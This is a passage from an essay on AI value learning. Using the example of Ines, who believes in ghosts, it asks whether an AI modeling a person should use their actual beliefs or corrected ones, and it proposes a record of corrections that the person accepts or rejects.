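Demski accepts the result and adds that theorems deriving a unique utility function from choices usually need an impractical number of choices, as Halpern and Piermont's method does. As a remedy, Demski describes giving the AI the assumptions people already use to understand each other. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an early attempt, in which the planner starts out roughly rational and then adapts to fit an irrational agent's behavior.

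The same difficulty arises in formalizing beliefs. Ines's answer about the distant market could be a slip, or she could believe that ghosts stay close to home. A model in which ghosts stay close to home and Ines answers carefully can fit what she says as well as one in which ghosts see everything and she occasionally slips. Her explanation would also be behavior, so asking for one helps only if the modeler assumes that it is not another slip. The students who treated savings as evidence about the trade deficit could likewise have been making an error or expressing what they believed. Deadlines and repeated questions helped psychologists tell which only because they had assumptions about how errors occur.

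### Who makes the corrections

The best reason to formalize Ines's actual beliefs is that they are hers. She can recognize them, check them and object if the modeler gets them wrong. A modeler who corrects them may bring in their own opinions without noticing. Someone who dislikes religion might remove the ghosts and also treat her respect for her ancestors as part of the mistake. Yudkowsky favors extrapolation by an AI but thinks a friend should not extrapolate beyond what the other person would readily agree to, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too inclined to meddle. An AI could start from Ines's actual beliefs and still tell her that the ghosts aren't real, because those beliefs include views about what counts as good evidence.

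The case for corrected beliefs starts from what Ines wants. She burns incense because she thinks it makes someone happy, and she probably wouldn't want an AI that knew better to let her spend half her income on it. She probably also wants her beliefs to be true, and that wish is as much her own as the belief in ghosts. Contradictory beliefs are also hard to use, since they can imply both that a lie should be told and that it shouldn't. Even modelers who try to record her actual beliefs have to decide which of her answers are slips.

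A modeler can combine the two by keeping the actual model as a record and listing each correction separately, with the reason for it and whether Ines accepted it. The AI would act on corrections that she accepts once somebody explains them, such as the one about incense. It would leave the question of honesty open until she decides, and do nothing irreversible before then.

This makes the modeler's choices visible, but it takes a lot of Ines's time, and the AI still influences the result by choosing whether to mention the nearby town before the ghosts. It also fails for people who don't want to know, like the person Carlsmith imagines who would deliberately close off inquiry and keep their false beliefs. If Ines had asked never to hear evidence against ghosts, the AI would have to override her wish or let her keep burning incense for ghosts that don't exist.
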